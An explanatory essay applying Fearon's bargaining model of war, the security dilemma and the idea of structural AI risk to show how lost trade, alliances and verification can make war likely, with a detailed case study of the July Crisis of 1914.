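# How the loss of economic, political and informational restraints can lead to wars nobody planned

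## What keeps rivals from fighting, and how removing it raises the risk

In the study of war, a restraint is any condition that makes fighting less attractive to a government than not fighting. Economic restraints come from trade and from supplies, such as oil, that a war would cut off. Political restraints include treaties that a government values, peacekeepers who stand between two armies, and the damage leaders would suffer at home from a war their public did not want. Informational restraints consist of reliable knowledge about how strong the other side is, what it would fight for, and whether it has scrapped the missiles it promised to scrap. Governments get some of this knowledge from diplomats and spies, and some from verification, meaning the inspections, data exchanges and monitoring that let one side check what the other has or does.

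These kinds of restraint overlap. An arms treaty with inspectors is a political restraint because breaking it has consequences, and an informational one because the inspectors count warheads. A government that leaves such a treaty gives up both restraints, even if it only wanted to escape the limits on its weapons.

Governments often remove restraints for reasons that have little to do with wanting a war. They impose sanctions to punish a rival, leave a treaty because they think the other side is cheating, or ban an export to protect a technology. How can these decisions make war more likely, and how much do they explain if a government still had to order the attack?

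### Two meanings of "nobody planned it"

Strategists classify escalation by what the actor intended. *Pathways to Disaster* (van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs, 2023), a brief on the nuclear dangers of Russia's war in Ukraine, uses three categories from a 2008 RAND Corporation study. In deliberate escalation, an actor intensifies a conflict, knowing how the other side will interpret the move. Accidental escalation follows from an unauthorised act or a technical failure, as when a crew fires without orders or a warning computer shows missiles that do not exist. In inadvertent escalation, an actor does what it intended but crosses a line that it did not know mattered to the other side. An air force might bomb a radar station to protect its planes, for example, without realising that the enemy also relies on the station to detect a nuclear attack.

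The phrase "a war nobody planned" can mean that the people who removed a restraint did not intend to raise the risk of war, or that nobody chose the war. A government can close off trade with a rival for domestic reasons, without ever thinking about war, and the rival's leaders can then weigh up their position and decide to attack. The first claim is true of that war, but the second is false because the rival's leaders chose it. Evidence for the first claim is therefore not evidence for the second, though the two are easy to confuse.

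Specialists tend to doubt the second claim. The political scientist James Fearon reported in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most historians and political scientists think leaders wanted many or most wars, in the sense that they saw them as a costly but worthwhile gamble. The First World War is the most commonly proposed exception, but historians disagree about whether it was one.

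But Fearon thought the distinction between wanted and unwanted wars missed the real puzzle, which is why the two sides failed to find a settlement that gave each about what it could expect from fighting, without the fighting. Even a leader who wants what a war would bring would rather get it without a war, and the loser would be better off handing over the same thing without the destruction. This makes it possible to replace the vague question of whether losing a restraint caused a war with a more exact one, which is how the loss changed the set of settlements that both sides preferred to war.

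### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. In a peaceful settlement, A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, B wins everything with probability 1 − p, and each suffers losses worth c. A therefore expects p − c from war and prefers any larger share. B expects 1 − p − c and prefers any settlement in which A's share is smaller than p + c. Both sides therefore prefer any split in which A's share is between p − c and p + c to war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists whenever c is greater than zero.

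Fearon illustrates this with two people who can either divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both are better off with any division that gives each of them more than $30.

The result assumes that the parties can divide the thing in dispute and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon found the first assumption less restrictive than it sounds, since states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other matters (the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia). He also treats each state as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars. The model therefore leaves out leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses, though he says such cases matter a great deal in practice. The model also measures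 c relative to the value of the prize, so the same casualties make c smaller when more is at stake.

Fearon's version has no separate term for trade, but one is easy to add. Suppose trade between A and B is worth t to each and war would destroy it. Each side now has more to lose by fighting, so the range runs from p − c − t to p + c + t.

If A has a 50% chance of winning a war (p = 0.5), and each side would lose 10% of the value of what they are disputing by fighting (c = 0.1) and another 15% through lost trade (t = 0.15), then both sides prefer any settlement that gives A between 25% and 75% of that value to war. Without trade, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

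The range still exists, but it is now less than half as wide. Losing trade does not itself cause war, at least between two states that agree about the odds and can keep a bargain. An even split would survive the change without renegotiation. A split that gave A only 0.30 would fail, because A accepted it when it had trade to lose and now expects 0.40 from fighting. Both states would still prefer some other split to war, but their governments have to negotiate it just after a rupture in their relations.

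The arithmetic also shows a limit on trade as a weapon, because trade restrains a government only while the government still has it to lose. Once an embargo has ended the trade, going to war no longer puts it at risk, and only a believable offer to resume it restores the restraint.

Other restraints affect different parts of the model. A public that would punish its leaders for a war adds to c. Inspectors bring the two sides' estimates of p closer together. Peacekeepers and buffer zones make a surprise attack less useful. How well trade keeps the peace in practice is a contested statistical question, but in the model it leaves room for mistakes that could otherwise lead to war.

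### Misjudgement

Suppose A overconfidently puts its chance of winning at 0.75, while B still puts A's chance at 0.5. With trade, A will settle for anything above 0.75 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.50 and B will concede anything up to 0.75, so they can make a deal. Without trade, the same misjudgement rules out a deal, because A insists on at least 0.65 and B will go no higher than 0.60. In general, a deal is possible as long as A's estimate exceeds B's by no more than 2(c + t), which is 0.50 with trade and 0.20 without.

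The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon showed that war can begin even when they agree about strength, if one side is unsure how willing the other is to bear the costs of fighting. In the simplest version of his model, A makes one demand, and B either gives way or fights. Suppose p is still 0.5 and A's cost is still 0.1, but B's cost can be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, and only B knows the true figure.

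Without trade, A could play safe by demanding 0.50, which B will accept whatever its costs are. But A does slightly better on average by demanding 0.55, even though there is a one in four chance that B has low costs and will fight rather than give way. With trade at stake, A's best demand is 0.65, which B is certain to accept, and demanding more is no longer worth the risk of losing the trade. A can get a bigger share because B also has more to lose. Losing trade therefore raises the risk of war from zero to one in four, although a settlement acceptable to both sides existed the whole time. A did not plan a war, but it knowingly accepted the risk of one.

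A cannot learn how much B is willing to suffer just by asking. B has every reason to sound tough whatever the truth is, which Fearon calls an incentive to misrepresent, and A knows this. To be believed, B has to do something that a bluffer would find too damaging or risky, such as mobilising troops or committing itself in public. The most convincing signals often carry a real danger of war.

Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 with different estimates of who would win. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan and saw no need to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might well have compromised.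 But if Japan had simply announced that its army was excellent, no one would have believed it, and fully explaining how it meant to win would have given away the plan.

Verification is useful because it lets a government learn something about a rival without taking the rival's word. It cannot reveal everything, since war plans and resolve are hard to inspect.

There is some reason to doubt that hidden information about military strength causes most misjudgements. If it did, leaders who saw a rival stand firm in a crisis should sometimes have concluded that the rival was stronger than they had thought. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case of this, although leaders do often revise their views of a rival's resolve. He suggested that differences in how people reason about a complicated war may explain more of the disagreement than secrets do. If he is right, more data will reduce the disagreement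 less than one would hope.

### The advantage of striking first

The two sides can also fail to settle when neither has misjudged anything. One reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will have reason to break it later. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a fair fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to do so.

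A first-strike advantage raises the chance of winning for whichever side attacks first, so each state has a reason to attack even if both would prefer peace. Call the advantage f, and let p be A's chance of winning without it. A then wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if B does. A peaceful split now has to be good enough to keep each side from launching a surprise attack. This raises the smallest share A will accept by f and lowers the largest share B will concede by f, so the range of splits that both prefer to war narrows by 2f.

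With f = 0.15 and trade in place, the width falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and any share for A between 0.40 and 0.60 still holds. Without trade, it falls from 0.2 to −0.1, so no share holds. At an even split, each side then gets 0.50 from keeping the peace but expects 0.55 from a surprise attack. If both attack at once, each expects only 0.40. Both would prefer the even split to that, but neither can trust the other to stick to it.

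Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. When weapons and geography create such an advantage, it usually lasts for years, and rivals remain at peace during that time. He thought it more plausible that the advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides prefer to war, which makes every other problem harder to solve. On this view, the danger to watch for is a government shutting down trade or sending peacekeepers home while forces are deployed in a way that favors whoever strikes first.

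A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. While both rivals have this capability, attacking first gains very little. Anything that casts doubt on it brings back the incentive to attack first.

### A shift in power

The other commitment problem arises when the balance of power shifts over time. Suppose the dispute runs over two periods, with a prize of 1 in each. A would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and, having grown stronger, 0.7 in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the whole prize in both. Fighting causes a one-time loss of 0.1, but it also ends trade permanently. B has to decide whether to fight now or wait.

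If B waits, A can offer it at most the entire prize in the first period. Both sides know in advance that A will be strong in the second period and will take everything it can short of provoking a war.

| B's payoffs | With trade | Without trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fight now: 0.7 chance of the prize in both periods | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Cost of fighting | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Trade lost in two periods | −0.30 | 0 |
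| Total from fighting now | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Wait: most B can get in the first period | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What a stronger A leaves B in the second | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Most B can get by waiting | 1.05 | 1.20 |

B waits if there is trade but attacks if there isn't. The result is a preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. No one has miscalculated, and B is not under threat of attack. As Fearon stressed, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong. A would willingly promise to be moderate in the second period, and in this example it would do much better by keeping that promise than by fighting now. But nothing would force A to keep it once A had grown stronger.

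Trade also has a drawback for B in this example. In the second period B gets 0.05 with trade and 0.20 without, because dependence on trade makes B easier to coerce. Trade keeps the peace here only because B would lose two periods of trade by fighting now. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.55, B would wait with or without trade. So losing a restraint tips the decision only if the shift in power is large, or the declining side believes it will be, which is why expectations about AI matter in the rivalry between the United States and China.

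The Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union shows the same problem in a dispute over territory. Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there. Both sides might have preferred a small concession to war, but a concession that strengthens the side demanding it makes further demands more likely.

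A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon reads the old European custom of "compensation" as an example, in which a power that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it. He also doubts that preventive fears alone are enough to cause a war, and thinks they mostly make leaders more willing to take risks they would otherwise refuse.

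Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many pairs of states have private information and cannot bind themselves to agreements, yet most of the time they don't fight. On this view, whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. If Gartzke is right, losing any of these restraints changes the probability of war, and the outcome of a single crisis cannot prove whether the loss mattered.

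### The security dilemma and inadvertent escalation

Governments can change the odds of winning and the advantage of striking first, which have so far been treated as fixed, and they often do so while trying only to protect themselves. The security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so that the other responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He pointed out that in ordinary life people can protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, for example by putting bars on their windows, whereas a navy built to protect a state's own shipping can also blockade other states. Jervis quotes the British leader Ramsay MacDonald, who explained his country's naval policy to the Japanese between the world wars: "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." Jervis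 comments that the trouble lay in the consequences of British policy, not in British wishes.

He gives a small example of a planner's reasoning. In a 1903 memorandum on the defence of India, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one. If both did, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

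Jervis compares relations between states to Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will all eat well if everyone stays at his post to trap a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the rest lose the stag. Even a hunter who would prefer the stag may chase the rabbit because he suspects that somebody else is about to. Whether hunters stay at their posts, or states refrain from arming, depends partly on how badly they would suffer if the others let them down. A state that can survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack does not need to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see how trouble on the Continent developed. Austria had strong powers all around it, felt that it could not wait, and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Mutual suspicion is also less dangerous when defence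 is easier than attack, and when a defensive force looks different from an offensive one.

Losing one restraint can put pressure on the others. A state that can no longer observe its rival's forces may arm for the worst case. Its rival can see this buildup and will respond.

Fearon objected that the security dilemma does not explain war by itself. Insecure states that arm against each other still have a bargaining range, so an explanation must also show why they don't settle within it. The objection seems right, but the dilemma can still help cause war. Arming can shift p, which creates fears of decline, and it can raise f. Either change can break a bargain that would otherwise have held.

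Once fighting has begun, similar pressures can carry it further than anyone intended. Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) examined how a conventional war between East and West in 1980s Europe might have turned nuclear. It concluded that ordinary fighting by land, sea and air could naturally lead to nuclear war, even if no accident occurred and nobody preferred such a war. Posen identified three sources of this danger, the first being the security dilemma, in which operations that one side thinks of as defensive can threaten the other side's nuclear forces. The second is the fog of war, which leaves commanders unsure whether an attack on their radars and communications is part of the conventional battle or the start of something worse. The third is offensive doctrine. Military organisations tend to prefer attack, and they plan operations deep in enemy territory without much thought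 about which nuclear systems lie in the way.

Van Hooft and colleagues applied this framework to Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and added the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces at the same bases and on the same missiles. They judged that the risk of inadvertent escalation had risen on every count. The increase was smallest in the mixing of forces and largest in the organisation of the Russian military, where they saw strained relations with civilian leaders and a nuclear elite with its own ideology. They also worried that Russia was using up missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, and might feel it had to use the rest before it lost them. These are expert judgements about things nobody can measure, but they show how a war that weakens a nuclear state can remove restraints, including ones its opponents would like to keep. Their recommendations to NATO governments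 include caution about cyber attacks on Russian command systems and more contact with Russian officers.

### Structural risk, and four questions

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought this way of thinking into the debate about artificial intelligence in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, people who worked on AI policy mostly divided the dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. With an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Similarly, a technology can work exactly as designed, in the hands of people who mean well, and still change their situation so that they take greater risks. They called this a structural perspective. Structural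 risk is accordingly risk that comes from the incentives and conditions actors face, and not from one actor's malice or one system's failure.

Their main example was nuclear deterrence. If AI helped a state find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival might doubt its own second-strike capability and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. In the model's terms, AI would have raised f. The resulting war might involve no AI. They said nobody yet knew how plausible this scenario was.

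They also looked at how competition, in turn, affects the way people build and use AI. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would compare badly with competitors' cars. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of argument to whole organisations in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They claim that AI developers are drifting toward failure as NASA did before it lost *Challenger*, Boeing before two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, and the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island.

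*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a fairly sharp test for structural risk, a category critics call too vague to be of much use. A harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have been enough to prevent it. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and describes structural risks as a much bigger category than the others, with risks that often need separate remedies. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, warns against treating structure as a category. Any risk has some structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the total is structural. In a later comment under the post, its author also called it confusing to label risks by whether they are "mostly" due to incentives, since malice, incompetence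 and incentives are usually mixed together.

Researchers also disagree about how the terms used for AI risks affect who gets blamed. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that a side effect developers knew about is not an accident, and that calling it one lets them off too lightly. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "structural" sounds even more forgiving. People call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a problem "in the structure" seems to be nobody's fault.

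Shah's point applies even more strongly to wars. By Google DeepMind's test, hardly any war would count as structural, because in nearly every case someone could have declined to give the order. It seems better to drop the label but still ask what conditions made a war likely. That question is compatible with asking who started the war, and an account that answers only one of them is incomplete.

For any particular war or crisis, that comes down to four questions:

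1. Which restraint went, and why? Someone may have removed it on purpose, or it may have worn away while no one was paying attention.
2. By what mechanism did the loss raise the risk? "Tensions rose" is not an answer. The loss should have made a misjudgement more dangerous, given an advantage to whoever moved first, made waiting look worse than fighting, or led one side across a line that it could not see.
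3. What did the leaders intend, both when the restraint went and when the shooting started? Intention comes in degrees. Lawyers distinguish a result that someone wanted from a side effect that they knew would follow, and both of these from recklessness and from negligence. A leader who removed a restraint after hearing a clear warning belongs somewhere on that scale, but not at the innocent end.
4. What rival explanation fits the same facts? The usual one is that a government wanted the war, or wanted something that only a war could get it, and would have fought with the restraint in place.

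## Europe before 1914: alliances, war plans and the fear of falling behind

The First World War grew out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Within thirty-seven days the quarrel had drawn in five of Europe's six great powers, and the war killed more than ten million people. Germany and Austria-Hungary fought on one side. Their ally Italy, the sixth power, stayed out at first. France, Russia and Britain, known at the time as the Entente, fought on the other side. France and Russia were allies, and Britain had settled its colonial disputes with both. No two of the six powers had fought each other since 1871, although they had come close several times.

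### How crises used to end

For most of that period the great powers settled their disputes through mediation or at a conference. In *July Crisis 1914* (1914-1918-online), the historian Annika Mombauer treats this record of avoided wars as essential background to the First World War. *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) covers the main cases. Britain and France nearly fought over Siam in 1893 and over Fashoda in Africa in 1898, and each time one of them backed down. In 1905 Germany challenged France over Morocco, but it backed down after only Austria-Hungary supported it at the conference that followed. It backed down again in 1911, after sending a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir.

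Each of these settlements had a loser. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, which Serbia wanted, and Germany threatened Russia with war if it mobilised. Russia, still recovering from its defeat by Japan, backed down and made Serbia do the same. Governments learned from such episodes that the side showing more resolve got its way, and those that had given in became less willing to do so again. The great powers could still have called a conference in 1914, but two of the governments that would have had to attend no longer wanted one.

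Alliances became more rigid over the same years. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had said that Balkan questions could never be a reason for Germany to go to war, and he kept up a treaty with Russia alongside his alliance with Austria-Hungary. His successors let the Russian treaty lapse in 1890, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France. That left Austria-Hungary as Germany's only dependable ally among the great powers. Germany held Austria-Hungary back during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, then worried that doing so had damaged the alliance.

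French support for Russia became firmer at about the same time. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg points to a French calculation that Russia would certainly fight if a war began in the Balkans but might stand aside from a purely Franco-German quarrel. Mombauer finds the same reasoning in Berlin, where leaders knew that a Balkan war would involve Austria-Hungary and a Moroccan one might not. So if war had to come, both Germany and France had reason to prefer that it start in the Balkans, where small wars kept breaking out.

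The alliances began as deterrents, and Mombauer cites the view that they generally restrained war. But they could restrain war only while the stronger partner was willing to say no to the weaker one.

### War plans and the expected shift in power

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its war plan relied on Russia mobilizing slowly. Germany and France each needed about two weeks to assemble their armies at the frontier. German planners estimated that Russia, with longer distances and fewer railways, would need about six. They planned to use that time to defeat France by attacking through Belgium, and then turn east.

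Mobilisation was an enormous operation, and France's alone took between five and eight thousand trains, according to HuffPost. The German plan was unusually dangerous because it sent troops into Belgium within days of the order to mobilise. Russia could mobilise and then wait behind its border, but Germany could not do so without giving up its plan. The German timetable therefore created a security dilemma, because even a precautionary Russian mobilisation would use up the weeks that Germany needed.

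Germany's advantage was also about to shrink. Russia already had a peacetime army of about 1.4 million men, compared with roughly 800,000 in Germany. An expansion programme that became law in the summer of 1914 was to add nearly half a million more by 1917, and new railways would cut the time Russia needed to concentrate its forces to less than three weeks. The German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said in 1914 that Germany was still "more or less a match" for its enemies but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". He recalled the army's advice as "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years."

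Gartzke and Lupu object that Germany was a rising power, so fear of decline cannot explain its choice. Its economy was growing, but its generals thought its odds in a future war were getting worse. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose work Trachtenberg discusses, raises a better objection. He argues that Germany was spending only 3.5% of its national income on its armed forces and could have afforded more, but its political institutions could not raise the money. If so, the government could have tried to tax and borrow more instead of fighting early, though it would have had to overcome serious resistance at home.

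Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the debate, adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, nevertheless thought their fears reasonable. The commitment problem helps explain how both can be right. German leaders could reasonably fear Russia without evidence that it planned to attack, because no Russian government could have guaranteed that its successors would be moderate in 1917. But the less likely an attack was, the less sense it made to fight a terrible war to prevent it.

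### From 28 June to 4 August

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb named Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Mombauer recounts that Princip and two of his fellow conspirators had come from Belgrade with weapons from the Serbian state arsenal. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, though his government had not approved it. Franz Ferdinand had opposed a war against Serbia, so his murder also removed a restraint within Austria-Hungary. He had clashed over the issue with the chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, who asked for mobilisation the day after the killing.

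Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, first wanted to know what Germany would do. The German ambassador in Vienna had been advising caution, until Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote in the margin of his report that this was none of the ambassador's business. On 5 July the Kaiser promised full support even if war with Russia followed. This promise, known as the blank cheque, removed the restraint that had held Austria-Hungary back in the two previous years. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought Germany might gain even without a war, since the Entente could break apart if Russia or France refused to fight.

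At a meeting on 7 July, all the Austro-Hungarian ministers except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, agreed that a diplomatic victory would be worthless, even one that humiliated Serbia, and that they should make demands Serbia was almost certain to refuse. This ruled out the sort of outcome that had ended earlier crises.

Austria-Hungary's leaders then delayed their ultimatum to Serbia, because many of their soldiers were on harvest leave and the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was about to visit St Petersburg. They timed it for 23 July, when he would be leaving by sea, so that French and Russian leaders could not discuss it face to face. Leading figures in Vienna and Berlin went on holiday to appear calm. The other governments expected some reaction to the murder, but they learned how severe the demands were only twelve days before the crisis became a general war.

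Serbia had forty-eight hours to answer Austria-Hungary's ultimatum. It accepted almost all the demands, but the Austrian minister in Belgrade had orders to break off relations whatever the reply, and he left that evening. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, repeatedly proposed a conference. Germany gave the idea half-hearted support and Austria-Hungary did not take it up. On 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and soon began shelling Belgrade, so a mediator now had to persuade it to stop a war it had already started.

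On 24 and 25 July, Russia's leaders advised Serbia not to resist an invasion, but decided to support Serbia even if this meant war. From 26 July they carried out the "period preparatory to war", a set of measures that would speed up a later mobilisation. They tried to keep these measures secret, but German intelligence found out. On 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's position was getting worse by the day.

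On 29 July Bethmann learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only. Grey warned Germany the same day that Britain would probably join a continental war. At three the next morning Bethmann told Vienna to accept a negotiated solution, while German generals were still urging their Austrian colleagues to hurry. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilisation. Grey then made his most useful offer, that Britain would leave France and Russia to the consequences if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. It came too late, because news of the Russian mobilisation reached Berlin at about the time he was drafting it.

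Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. The German ambassador in London then mistakenly reported that Britain might stay neutral, and for a few hours the Kaiser hoped to send the whole army east. But the general staff had prepared to attack in the west, and Moltke insisted that it could not improvise another deployment. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August and Belgium on 4 August. The invasion of Belgium gave Grey the reason he needed to bring a divided government into the war, and Britain declared war the same day.

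A war plan meant to save time had spread a conflict over Serbia to France, Belgium and Britain. Trachtenberg thinks Britain would probably have stayed out if Germany had remained on the defensive in the west, and he finds it hard to understand why German leaders never dealt with such an obvious problem.

### Did the timetables take over?

The best-known account of the war as an accident is based on the last week of the crisis. Barbara Tuchman wrote that leaders tried to step back but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward," and A. J. P. Taylor called it war by timetable.

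Trachtenberg challenged this in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) and returned to the subject in 2017. He argued that political leaders understood what mobilisation meant. When the Russians ordered general mobilisation, they knew that a German attack would almost certainly follow. They went ahead because they had come to think war was unavoidable and did not want to enter it unprepared. Their earlier secrecy supports this, since they would have had little reason to hide measures they considered harmless.

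He also argued that nobody can separate the diplomacy from the military measures that supposedly cut it short. German leaders had assumed that Russia was bluffing, and Bethmann began to press for a settlement only once Russia had mobilised against Austria-Hungary. Words alone would not have convinced him. But the mobilisation also gave the German generals a reason to fight at once, because it suggested that a hostile Russia would be impossible to live with once it had grown stronger.

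This seems to refute the claim that leaders lost control to the railways, but the timetables still mattered because the war plans shortened the time available for negotiation. Fewer than three days passed between Bethmann's telegram to Vienna and the German declaration of war on Russia. The governments had also hardly tried to work out terms. Trachtenberg calls it astonishing how little thought any of them gave to what a settlement might look like, in particular to how Austria-Hungary could get satisfaction while Serbia kept its sovereignty.

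Van Evera (1984) argued that Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence stronger. Such a belief narrows the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war just as much when it is mistaken as when it is correct. But the evidence that German commanders held this belief has weakened. Moltke had predicted as early as 1905 that a war with France would be long and exhausting, and some staff studies concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French forces as its plan required.

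Lieber went further in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), using German military records that historians had long believed lost. He concluded that German leaders expected a long and bloody war, and that they provoked it to dominate the continent, not because they feared their enemies would attack first. The evidence of their pessimism is hard to reconcile with the idea that they stumbled into a war they thought would be short. It is weaker evidence of their aims, because people who fear decline may also risk a war they expect to be dreadful. Trachtenberg uses the same pessimism to argue against the picture of a confident aggressor.

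### Trade as the hard test

Before the war, imports and exports together came to about 38% of national product in Germany, 52% in Britain and 54% in France, and much of this trade was with one another. Many political scientists therefore cite 1914 as the great failure of the theory that trade keeps the peace.

Gartzke and Lupu reply that Europe contained two economic systems. In the first, Western European countries traded and invested heavily with one another, and Russia was also tied to them. In the second, the Balkan states, the Ottoman Empire and Austria-Hungary traded little with Russia or, with a few exceptions, with each other. Between 1871 and 1913, crises in the first system ended peacefully, while those in the second often led to war. The war of 1914 also began in the second system. The table uses their figures for 1913.

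| Pair | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Some direct evidence supports the view that economic ties mattered in the west. During the Agadir crisis of 1911, French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, share prices fell heavily, and German financiers asked their government to ease the crisis. The states that stayed out of the war also fit this view. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden all depended heavily on trade, while most of the states that joined later did not.

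In 1906, after Serbia had formed a customs union with Bulgaria and begun buying more from France, Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock. Serbia found other customers and no longer depended on the Austrian market. This commercial quarrel, known as the "Pig War", removed one of the few reasons the two governments had to avoid war. It also made Serbia keener to reach the sea through Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary annexed in 1908. Of the restraints that weakened before 1914, this trade comes closest to one that governments gave up without thinking about war.

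Gartzke and Lupu attribute the spread of the fighting to the alliances. German and Russian leaders both had a lot of trade to lose, so each doubted that the other would fight. To make their threats believable, Germany tied itself more closely to Austria-Hungary and Russia to Serbia. These partners had less to lose, and Germany and Russia in effect let them decide whether to fight. Each side had also seen the other back down and expected it to do so again. This matches a result from a version of Fearon's model that includes trade, in which a government demands more from a rival that has more to lose.

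The reply answers the crude charge that trade has no effect on the likelihood of war, because a single war cannot show this and it matters where this one began. But it does much less to explain why a Balkan war became a European one. In the data, no two countries traded more with each other than Germany and Russia, and the general war began when Germany declared war on Russia. Russia depended on this trade far more than Germany did, so the trade restrained Germany less.

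Germany did not simply hand its policy to Vienna, since it told Austria-Hungary to act quickly and on 30 July tried to make it stop. The collapse of the Ottoman Empire in the Balkans, and the fighting among new national states over its territory, could also explain the contrast between east and west. The trade data contain no 1913 figure for Serbia, so the comparison leaves out Austria-Hungary and Serbia, the pair of countries that started the war. Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they have shown a correlation and have not traced leaders' decisions to their concern for trade. They claim only that 1914 is poor evidence against the theory, and they are right, but it is not good evidence for the theory either.

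Trade could also cause friction. Gartzke and Lupu mention earlier research showing that tariffs between Germany and Russia were rising before the war. Still, the great powers were trading with each other in July 1914, and this restraint did not prevent the war.

### What the leaders wanted

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany had sought the war. *Russian War Guilt*, in the Claremont Review of Books, notes that he built much of his case on a programme of German war aims from September 1914, after the fighting had begun. He later claimed that the Kaiser and his commanders had decided on war at a meeting in December 1912. Almost all historians have since rejected that claim, and in 1988 Fischer denied having made it. He also thought that Germany's rulers hoped a war would protect them from the socialists at home. But in June 1914 Bethmann had predicted that a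 world war would strengthen the socialists and might bring down thrones.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread responsibility much more widely. Clark wrote that there was a smoking gun "in the hands of every major character", and described leaders caught up in their own one-sided accounts of events. He did not think they were passive, and held, for example, that Russia's decisions of 24 and 25 July made a general war much more likely. In *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?* (2014), Lebow similarly finds that leaders exaggerated their own constraints and others' freedom. Trachtenberg doubts that they were so deluded, because so much was at stake and what politicians say in a crisis is often tactical.

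The political scientist Dale Copeland defends a revised version of Fischer's case, arguing that by June 1914 Germany was the only power that preferred a continental war to continued peace, and that it did so because it feared Russia's growth. Copeland asks why Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary in July after restraining it in 1912 and 1913, and why it declared war on 1 August when a settlement was still possible. Trachtenberg answers that French and Russian leaders also thought in terms of preventive war. A senior French general wrote on 30 July that there would never be a better strategic opportunity, and on 6 August Poincaré feared that Germany might accept American mediation.

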